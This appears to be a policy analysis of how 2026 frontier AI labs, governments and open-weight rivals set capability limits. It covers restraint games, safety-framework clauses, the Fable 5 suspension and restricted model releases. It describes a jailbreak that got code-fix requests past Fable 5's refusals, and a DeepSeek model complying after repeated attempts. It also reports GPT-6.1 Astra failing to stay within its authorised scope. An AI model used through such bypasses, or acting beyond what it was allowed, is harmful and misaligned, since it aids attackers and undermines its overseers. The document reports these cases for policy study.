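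The payoffs also leave out accidents that hurt the whole industry. Suppose any release, by one developer or both, creates a risk of disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 3 on average. Releasing alone now brings 10 − 3 = 7, which is less than the 8 from joint restraint, so neither developer wants to go first. But if one releases, the other gets 2 by following and 0 by holding back, so it follows. Fear of an accident can thus remove the temptation to break an agreement, but the developers still need one because each has to trust that the other won't release.

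Restraint might also benefit the company that practises it, as Amodei expects from his "race to the top". He says he asks people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. In the table, releasing is worth 2 more than holding back whatever the other company does, so a good reputation alone would make restraint the better choice only if it were worth more than 2 per period. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruitment effect is real but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build the most powerful AI. That gives its competitors a reason to copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

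### What companies have promised to do about rivals

Two leading developers now account for competition in their safety frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February dropped the company's promise to reduce the risks of its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now lists the precautions it expects to take regardless of what others do, alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone.

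Anthropic's reason is essentially that a careful developer does worst by pausing alone. If the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay a model for safety reasons. It covers only "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them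 can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their safety standard and delay as needed to do so.

Anthropic's commitment to delay does not cover a close race against a careless competitor. If Anthropic has three close rivals and only two can show that their models are safe, it is not committed to delay, though it may still choose to.

Anthropic's promise also differs from the strategy in the repeated game, where each developer held back until it saw a breach. Anthropic promises to hold back in a close race only once it has strong evidence that the others are being careful. If companies can't see much of each other's safeguards, the agreement in the game may survive, but Anthropic's promise never takes effect. A trusted auditor could supply that evidence, and Anthropic suggests in the policy that standards bodies and auditors could conduct voluntary reviews of developers' safety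 arguments.

The policy still contains some limits that don't depend on rivals. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve existing protections for models that reach CB-1, its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other companies' models already pose, it must publish the comparison. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must also explicitly approve the risk report. These steps would slow a decision to join a race and make it more visible, but they wouldn't prevent it.

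*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. A conditional promise may therefore produce more honest reports about risk. Critics are more worried about what the company gave up. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose complaints Zvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects, among other things, to the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made anyway, including delaying Mythos.

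In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

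Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards quietly, but some become easier to meet as the competitor's behaviour gets worse. Once a competitor has given everybody a model that writes exploits, a second such model may add little to the total risk. And if the competitor's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI can weaken its own a lot and still be more protective than the competitor.

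*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it was rewriting the framework, and the clause may change with it. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to the same article, which gives some idea of what a less careful competitor could save. OpenAI has also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, and competition could put pressure on those extra practices first.

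Neither clause proves that a company will relax its safeguards. The threat of a response to a breach sustains cooperation in the repeated game, and it might deter a rival. But it can only deter a rival that would lose something when Anthropic or OpenAI responds. A developer that already releases everything and never expected restraint from others would lose little.

### How large a lead is enough?

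Even if the leading American companies agreed to slow down together, they might still worry about China. In the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects, or those projects will overtake them. The lead gives developers time to work on safety.

In November, Amodei said US models were generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the leading US companies were often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It was also holding back the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over China, but almost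 half of a three-month lead over an American rival. American rivals may therefore be a greater obstacle to a long delay than Chinese ones, and an agreement among US companies could make a real difference.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that any lead will seem large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, though they wanted stricter export controls to widen the gap. Qian thinks exaggerated accounts of Chinese progress make this worse. If Qian is right, a longer lead won't produce restraint unless governments and companies decide in advance how much of it they are willing to give up.

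### Developers who do not join

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and the companies planning SAFA are American. Hassabis's plan would also cover Chinese models, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make their developers submit them. Even a ban on untested models in the US market would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

A company that never joined an agreement can still weaken it. Suppose a third company sells what A and B withhold and takes some of their customers, which reduces the payoff for joint restraint from 8 to 6. If the other payoffs stay the same, the required discount factor doubles to (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. If that payoff falls below 5, A and B would rather release together than keep the agreement, however patient they are.

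In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the release came one day after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the model could give developers coding abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the price. Z.ai almost certainly did not build the model in response to the restriction, but customers who had lost Fable 5 had a cheap alternative almost immediately.

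Z.ai has taken some precautions against these risks. It signed the Seoul commitments, and in August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *GLM-5.3*, the description published with the weights, Z.ai writes that the model's cyber abilities "developed faster than we expected" and that the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests.

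Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners during those two weeks and then let anyone download it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their strongest cyber models. The episode is evidence that a Chinese developer will accept a delay for safety, but it also suggests that the delay may be short when the developer's business depends on open release.

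### How long a withheld capability stays withheld

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its earlier study, covering 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better.

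The method favors open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The gap grows to six months if the open model's main score has to be higher. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

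In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its tests of models released during most of 2025.

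The institute's testers met little resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. A long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker who waits for the open model can avoid the safeguards and also pay less.

Let *F*(*t*) be the best capability that closed developers have reached by month *t*, *C*(*t*) the most they offer the public, and *L* the lag of open models in months. If that lag stays constant, the best capability available to the public is

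*A*(*t*) = max(*C*(*t*), *F*(*t* − *L*)).

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a voluntary agreement among closed developers can keep a capability from the public for at most that long, even if every closed developer complies. After that, open-weight developers set the limit on what the public can do, although each closed company still controls what its own users get.

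If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model with cyber ability similar to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a restricted release in April 2026, would have appeared between August and November. There is reason to think it took longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it was at the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

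Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, provides similar evidence. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading US models, especially at the hardest stages of writing an exploit. Distillation (training one model on another's answers) may explain the difference. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, though nobody has proved this.

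If distillation helps rivals catch up, withholding a capability slows them, because they can't train on exploits that a closed model refuses to write. The lag for a withheld capability could then be longer than the average lag for capabilities that closed companies sell to everyone, and the calculation above would be too pessimistic about voluntary limits.

A test by the company Vals suggests the opposite. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an open DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks on two simulated corporate networks. Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. The models were following multi-step instructions, so the test may have required less independent skill than ExploitBench does. The gap could still be much larger than eight points on the hardest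 exploits. Restrictions may therefore end quickly for routine intrusion skills but last longer for the rarest ones.

A published model also doesn't reach everyone immediately. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A well-funded criminal group might therefore get a withheld ability months before an amateur with a gaming computer.

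### Using the delay for defence

A limit that fails after six months may still be worth having. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers get an open model that finds the same flaws. On this account, voluntary limits only have to last until those repairs are done.

According to Mathur, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei called this representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. An organisation with that many issues and a six-month window would have to fix about 100 a day. A hospital or a small town doesn't have its own frontier models and hundreds of engineers to help, as Anthropic does.

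The developers of an open-source program such as Firefox often publish a repair in the program's code before users receive the update, and an attacker can read the repair to work out what the flaw was. In October, Epoch researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to click a link for an attack to work. Users therefore remain at risk until they install the update, even after a programmer has written the repair.

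*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people began calling "Black October". Lambert's best guess is that more people and money were going into repairs behind the scenes, and he treats reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. That is plausible, since disclosures often come from people trying to fix things. But the overwork could also mean that defenders ran out of time to prepare before they finished the work.

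Open models can help defenders as well. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Experts he cites expect more attacks at first and a better balance later. A delay is therefore most useful if the companies that withhold a model give many defenders access to it. If they admit only a few large partners, everyone else may have to wait for the open version and get it the same day attackers do.

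The case for delay is weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a country needs much longer to develop a vaccine and vaccinate its population. AISI tested only cyber abilities, and it says the results do not support conclusions about other fields. If open models trail by a similar four to seven months in biology, that would be enough time to warn governments and perhaps to start stockpiling supplies, but probably not to protect the public from a new pathogen.

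## The case that governments will set the limit

A law can make it expensive for a developer to release a model that others would hold back. In the example of two developers, releasing a model was worth 2 units more than holding it back, whatever the other developer did. If a government imposed a fine of more than 2 units on every release, both developers would hold back without needing to trust each other. If it caught only half of the releases, the fine would have to be more than 4 units.

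People who expect governments to set the capability limit see voluntary standards as a stopgap until legislators decide what the law will require. They can also point to June 2026, when the US government used existing powers to take one of the most capable models in the world off the market.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The White House had begun to interfere with releases that spring. Zvi's *AI #167* reports that the White House vetoed an expansion of access to Mythos, and that Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, drew a parallel with FDA drug approval. Zvi thought the veto was probably illegal.

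Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June. On Friday, 12 June, the US government sent it a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and left its older models running.

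The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive goods and technology. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company. Export-control law also applies inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user, including people who reached the models through another company's software.

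The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to Zvi's *AI #173*, Amazon had told the officials about it, and they complained that Amodei did not take it seriously enough when they called him. The technique was apparently to give Fable 5 a program and ask it to fix the code. The model would refuse to attack a server, but its repairs revealed where the flaws were, and someone could use that information to write an attack.

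Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The US government later stopped the model because of a demonstration it received from another company.

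Anthropic's staff met officials in Washington the following Monday. The administration said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Zvi thought this was impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code has to be good at spotting insecure code. Access still came back after about 18 days. If Zvi is right, officials must have accepted a partial fix or decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought. By September Anthropic openly allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, so the order does not seem to have set a lasting limit on the ability that prompted it.

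For those 18 days, though, the order was clearly the binding limit on Fable 5, since Anthropic wanted to sell the model and had already judged its safeguards good enough. The order did not cover GPT-5.6, but fear of the same treatment reportedly led OpenAI to restrict that model at first. Shutting down one model may therefore lead developers to restrict later ones without being ordered to.

Export controls are still a crude way to limit capability. They govern who may receive a technology, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had found a way to exclude only foreigners. The letter also gave no details, so other developers had no threshold to test their own models against.

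### What Amodei wants the law to require

Anthropic had just asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. On 10 June, two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei thought Trump's executive order on voluntary cyber assessments should go further and make testing mandatory.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had previously asked only for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so he thought a detailed law might create useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. The hacking ability of Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had become definite enough for binding rules.

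Under his June plan, outside testers would examine the largest models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Officials could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

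Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants these criteria reviewed every year and eventually replaced with thresholds based on capability.

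If such a law had existed in June, the government would have had a clearer power to block models, but officials would have needed an outside assessment to support a finding that Fable 5 posed an unacceptable cyber risk. A demonstration passed on by Amazon would probably not have been enough.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which would also cover what a company does with a model before releasing it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test it, and regulators could block its training and internal use as well as its release. Unlike the June plan, which would have limited deployed capability, this one could also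 limit trained capability, because a regulator could stop a training run.

Amodei wants limits to apply this early because models now help to build their successors. He accepts AI as an assistant in that work but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds the next one without human involvement. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The wait it wants for all developers is more than four times as long, which is roughly what we would expect from the race between two developers.

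The last part of the plan concerns the overall pace. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the two methods Amodei considers. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggests that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, decide when a pause is justified. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

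Zvi supports mandatory tests but worries that they would have little effect, since the major labs already test their models and bring in outsiders. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an uncooperative company couldn't game.

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a model, but a leaked earlier draft of an Anthropic bill raises doubts about how usable that power would be. Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the draft seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model and would have overridden significant parts of state law. In the November essay, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule.

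After June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want protection from sudden orders. But a bar high enough to block an arbitrary order might also block a justified one, especially before an accident, when the evidence will usually be incomplete.

### OpenAI's movable limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they go beyond the usual worries about misuse and faulty training and argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be so hard for people to understand that nobody could control it.

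The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can still oversee what a model is doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text.

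Altman wrote on X that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but the essay relies on standards that the labs agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role. The essay also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a lab that broke it.

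OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A law that allowed inspections would give it that information more reliably than an agreement any lab could leave. Altman and Brockman make a good argument for a common limit, but if society is to choose that limit, as Altman wants, some public body has to be involved.

### The European Commission's powers

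The European Commission already has much of the power that Amodei wants Congress to create. The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the same figure that Anthropic's framework uses. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

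The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if these don't settle whether the developer complies or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

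These powers are only four months old, and there appears to be no public case yet of the Commission using them to fine a developer or remove a model. It may have asked for information in private. The Commission did not impose the restrictions on Mythos Preview, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 or GLM-5.3.

The threat of enforcement could still influence companies. But European law probably did not set the limit on Fable 5.1, since the model's cyber safeguards went beyond what Anthropic's legal compliance policy seemed to require.

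The Act also sets no maximum level of capability. Most of the leading American developers signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. Companies that sign the code agree to write their own safety frameworks and define their own levels of acceptable risk. The Commission can find a company's framework inadequate, but it starts from thresholds that the company chose.

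### Politics in Washington and London

Congress would have to pass Amodei's plan, and Trump would have to accept it or have his veto overridden. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, and InfoCom reports that he has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

The midterm elections in November 2026 improved the plan's chances. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that sweeping Democratic victories, along with public worry about security and the economy, made safety legislation more likely. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. But most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need either many Republican votes or Trump's consent.

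The AI bills closest to passing would not limit what American models can do. According to Zvi, the three that Amodei supports are Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They would tighten controls on exports of chips and other advanced technology, and lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. If they widened America's lead over China, politicians might be more willing to accept limits at home, though Qian doubts that any lead will seem large enough.

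A bargain over state laws might attract Republican votes. Much of the industry wants preemption, in which federal law would override state AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* pointed out in October 2025 that supporters of preemption had failed to find even 50 Senate votes for a moratorium on state laws. It proposed a narrower trade, in which Congress would regulate the most advanced models, give CAISI a formal mandate and perhaps require testing, but override state laws only on those issues. Anthropic's leaked draft seems to have been a version of this trade. Amodei's November position, which leaves states free to go further, offers supporters of preemption much less.

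Trump's preference for self-policing is also hard to reconcile with what his administration has done. It vetoed wider access to Mythos and shut down Fable 5 before it declined to back a standards body. The administration is evidently willing to limit a model it considers dangerous, but it has shown less interest in a law defining when it may do so.

Britain, which chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, plans to seek an agreement on AI there. The United States and China are both members, so an agreement could include Chinese developers that neither SAFA nor the White House accord covers. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations. Each country would still have to pass its own law, and Britain has not yet given AISI the power to block a release.

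### Can governments measure what they want to limit?

A government with the power to stop a model still has to know which models to stop. Amodei gave this difficulty as a reason for not seeking strict rules earlier, and the Fable 5 suspension suggests that it remains. Officials treated the jailbreak as a serious danger, while Anthropic considered it trivial and said it had received no detailed written evidence that could have resolved the disagreement.

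Poor measurement can make a careful regulator too strict. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 70, and that a regulator's test gives the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of approving a model that is exactly at 70, it has to set the highest permitted score at

70 − 1.645 × 10 ≈ 53.6.

A safe model with a true score of 60 would then fail about 74% of the time. If a better test reduced the standard deviation of the error to 3, the regulator could raise the highest permitted score to about 65.1, and the same model would fail less than 5% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a regulator would want the best tests available. Those tests may well belong to the developers, who have the most computing power and the longest access to the models.

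Governments can already measure some abilities themselves, as AISI and the NSA do with hacking. But their cyber tests would not show whether a model is likely to escape its developer's control, another of Amodei's four areas. Staffing is also a concern, and some of SAFA's planners already doubted that CAISI had enough resources.

Any test will also go out of date. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei complains. A law that named a fixed score might be obsolete before it took effect, which is a good reason to let an agency set the thresholds.

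Amodei's plan would ease the staff shortage by letting the government license private testers and by placing evaluators inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Zvi writes that the labs have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could compel access that companies won't grant voluntarily, which would give a government an advantage over SAFA even if both used the same testers.

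A government could use a benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI designed and still set a stricter limit than either company would choose. Setting the limit requires judging how much risk the public should bear, which takes fewer engineers than building the test. But if officials also depend on the companies to tell them which score is dangerous and which safeguards are enough, the law would enforce the industry's own limit. It would affect only companies that would otherwise have ignored that limit.

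## What decided the restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all held back models in 2026. Three of them chose the same kind of first customer, organisations that defend computer systems. The companies may have made similar decisions independently because they had similar models and similar worries, rather than because they followed a shared standard. The dates, the stated reasons and the models released in between mostly support this explanation.

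### Six decisions to hold back

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations after the model showed an unusually large jump in hacking ability. Fable 5, a more restricted version, came out for everyone else on 9 June, according to The Next Web. Anthropic made the original decision to restrict access itself, although the White House later vetoed a wider release. The company's old promise to pause can't explain its decision, because Anthropic had dropped that promise two months earlier, according to Semafor.

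OpenAI had a similar problem in August, when it paused GPT-6 Astra after the model triggered the company's safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI released Astra about a month later, having by then placed it at Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Of the six decisions, this one has the clearest connection to a written capability threshold, which OpenAI set itself.

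OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorised.

Vetting customers would not have solved that problem, because even a bank that promises not to attack anyone can't guarantee that the model will stay within its instructions. This may be why OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills to a few trusted testers but kept GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company.

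Google was next, announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Its first outside users were mainly partners in Google's Fairwind programme for cyber defenders. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets these organisations, restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell that access.

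According to *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, a summary by the regional news site Voice of Sikkim, Google said it restricted the release to prevent misuse in cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear attacks, make the model harder to manipulate, and improve its own ability to stop the model in the middle of a task. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model product, told CNBC that starting with a restricted release "gives us more confidence" and got the model to defenders quickly.

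After a short wait, Kavukcuoglu announced access to Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that people on Google's free plan still had to wait.

There is less evidence about Meta's decision. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he was also using it to argue that companies can restrain themselves. Without a test result or the length of the delay, it is hard to know how much Meta gave up.

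Amodei described the sixth decision in an essay published on 30 November. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

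News reports sometimes confused this pause with the six-week delay Amodei announced in the same essay. Johnson, for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, distinguishes the two and says Anthropic had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a delay to pretraining, and reports that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one caused it. The delay postpones the training of a future model, whereas the pause on releases limits deployed capability and has no fixed end date.

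| Decision | What prompted it | What the developer withheld | Who decided, and on what basis | Wait for a comparable public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Large jump in hacking ability | The whole model, from all but about 150 organisations | Anthropic's own judgement; White House later vetoed wider access | About two months (Fable 5); exploit writing still blocked |
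| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical level in cybersecurity | Full cyber functions, from all but a few testers | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework | None for most uses; advanced cyber functions still restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The whole model, from the public | OpenAI, after internal tests | 50 days from the report, if GPT-6.2 Astra is comparable |
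| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Concern about misuse and control | The whole model, from nearly everyone except vetted partners and Google staff | Google, through its Fairwind programme | 13 days for paying users; longer for free users |
| Meta's Muse model, disclosed in September | Safety and security concerns | A launch | Meta's own judgement | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pause, disclosed 30 November | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | New frontier models, from general users; full internal use of one model | Anthropic's own judgement | Continues until the classifiers improve |

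The last column depends heavily on what counts as comparable. People who wanted Mythos Preview to write ordinary software waited about two months, but those who wanted it for exploits had waited about eight months by December and were still waiting, because Anthropic blocks those requests even in its newest public model. That is longer than the usual lag of open-weight models, though the best open model in October had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. Withholding a narrow skill has therefore worked for longer than withholding a whole model.

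### What came out in October and November

Releases of stronger models did not stop or slow sharply in the autumn, as they should have if the leading developers had agreed on a general ceiling. Google made Argon widely available on 13 October. In the same month, OpenAI put GPT-6 into ChatGPT for all of the service's 1.2 billion users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a dated log of releases, records the release of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, so OpenAI had shelved the largest GPT-6.1 model without abandoning the smaller ones.

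Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, two days later. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 59 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google again gave selected cyber defenders access first and promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback and adjusting the guardrails. By 17 November Willison was comparing Carbon's work with that of OpenAI's newest models, which suggests access had widened.

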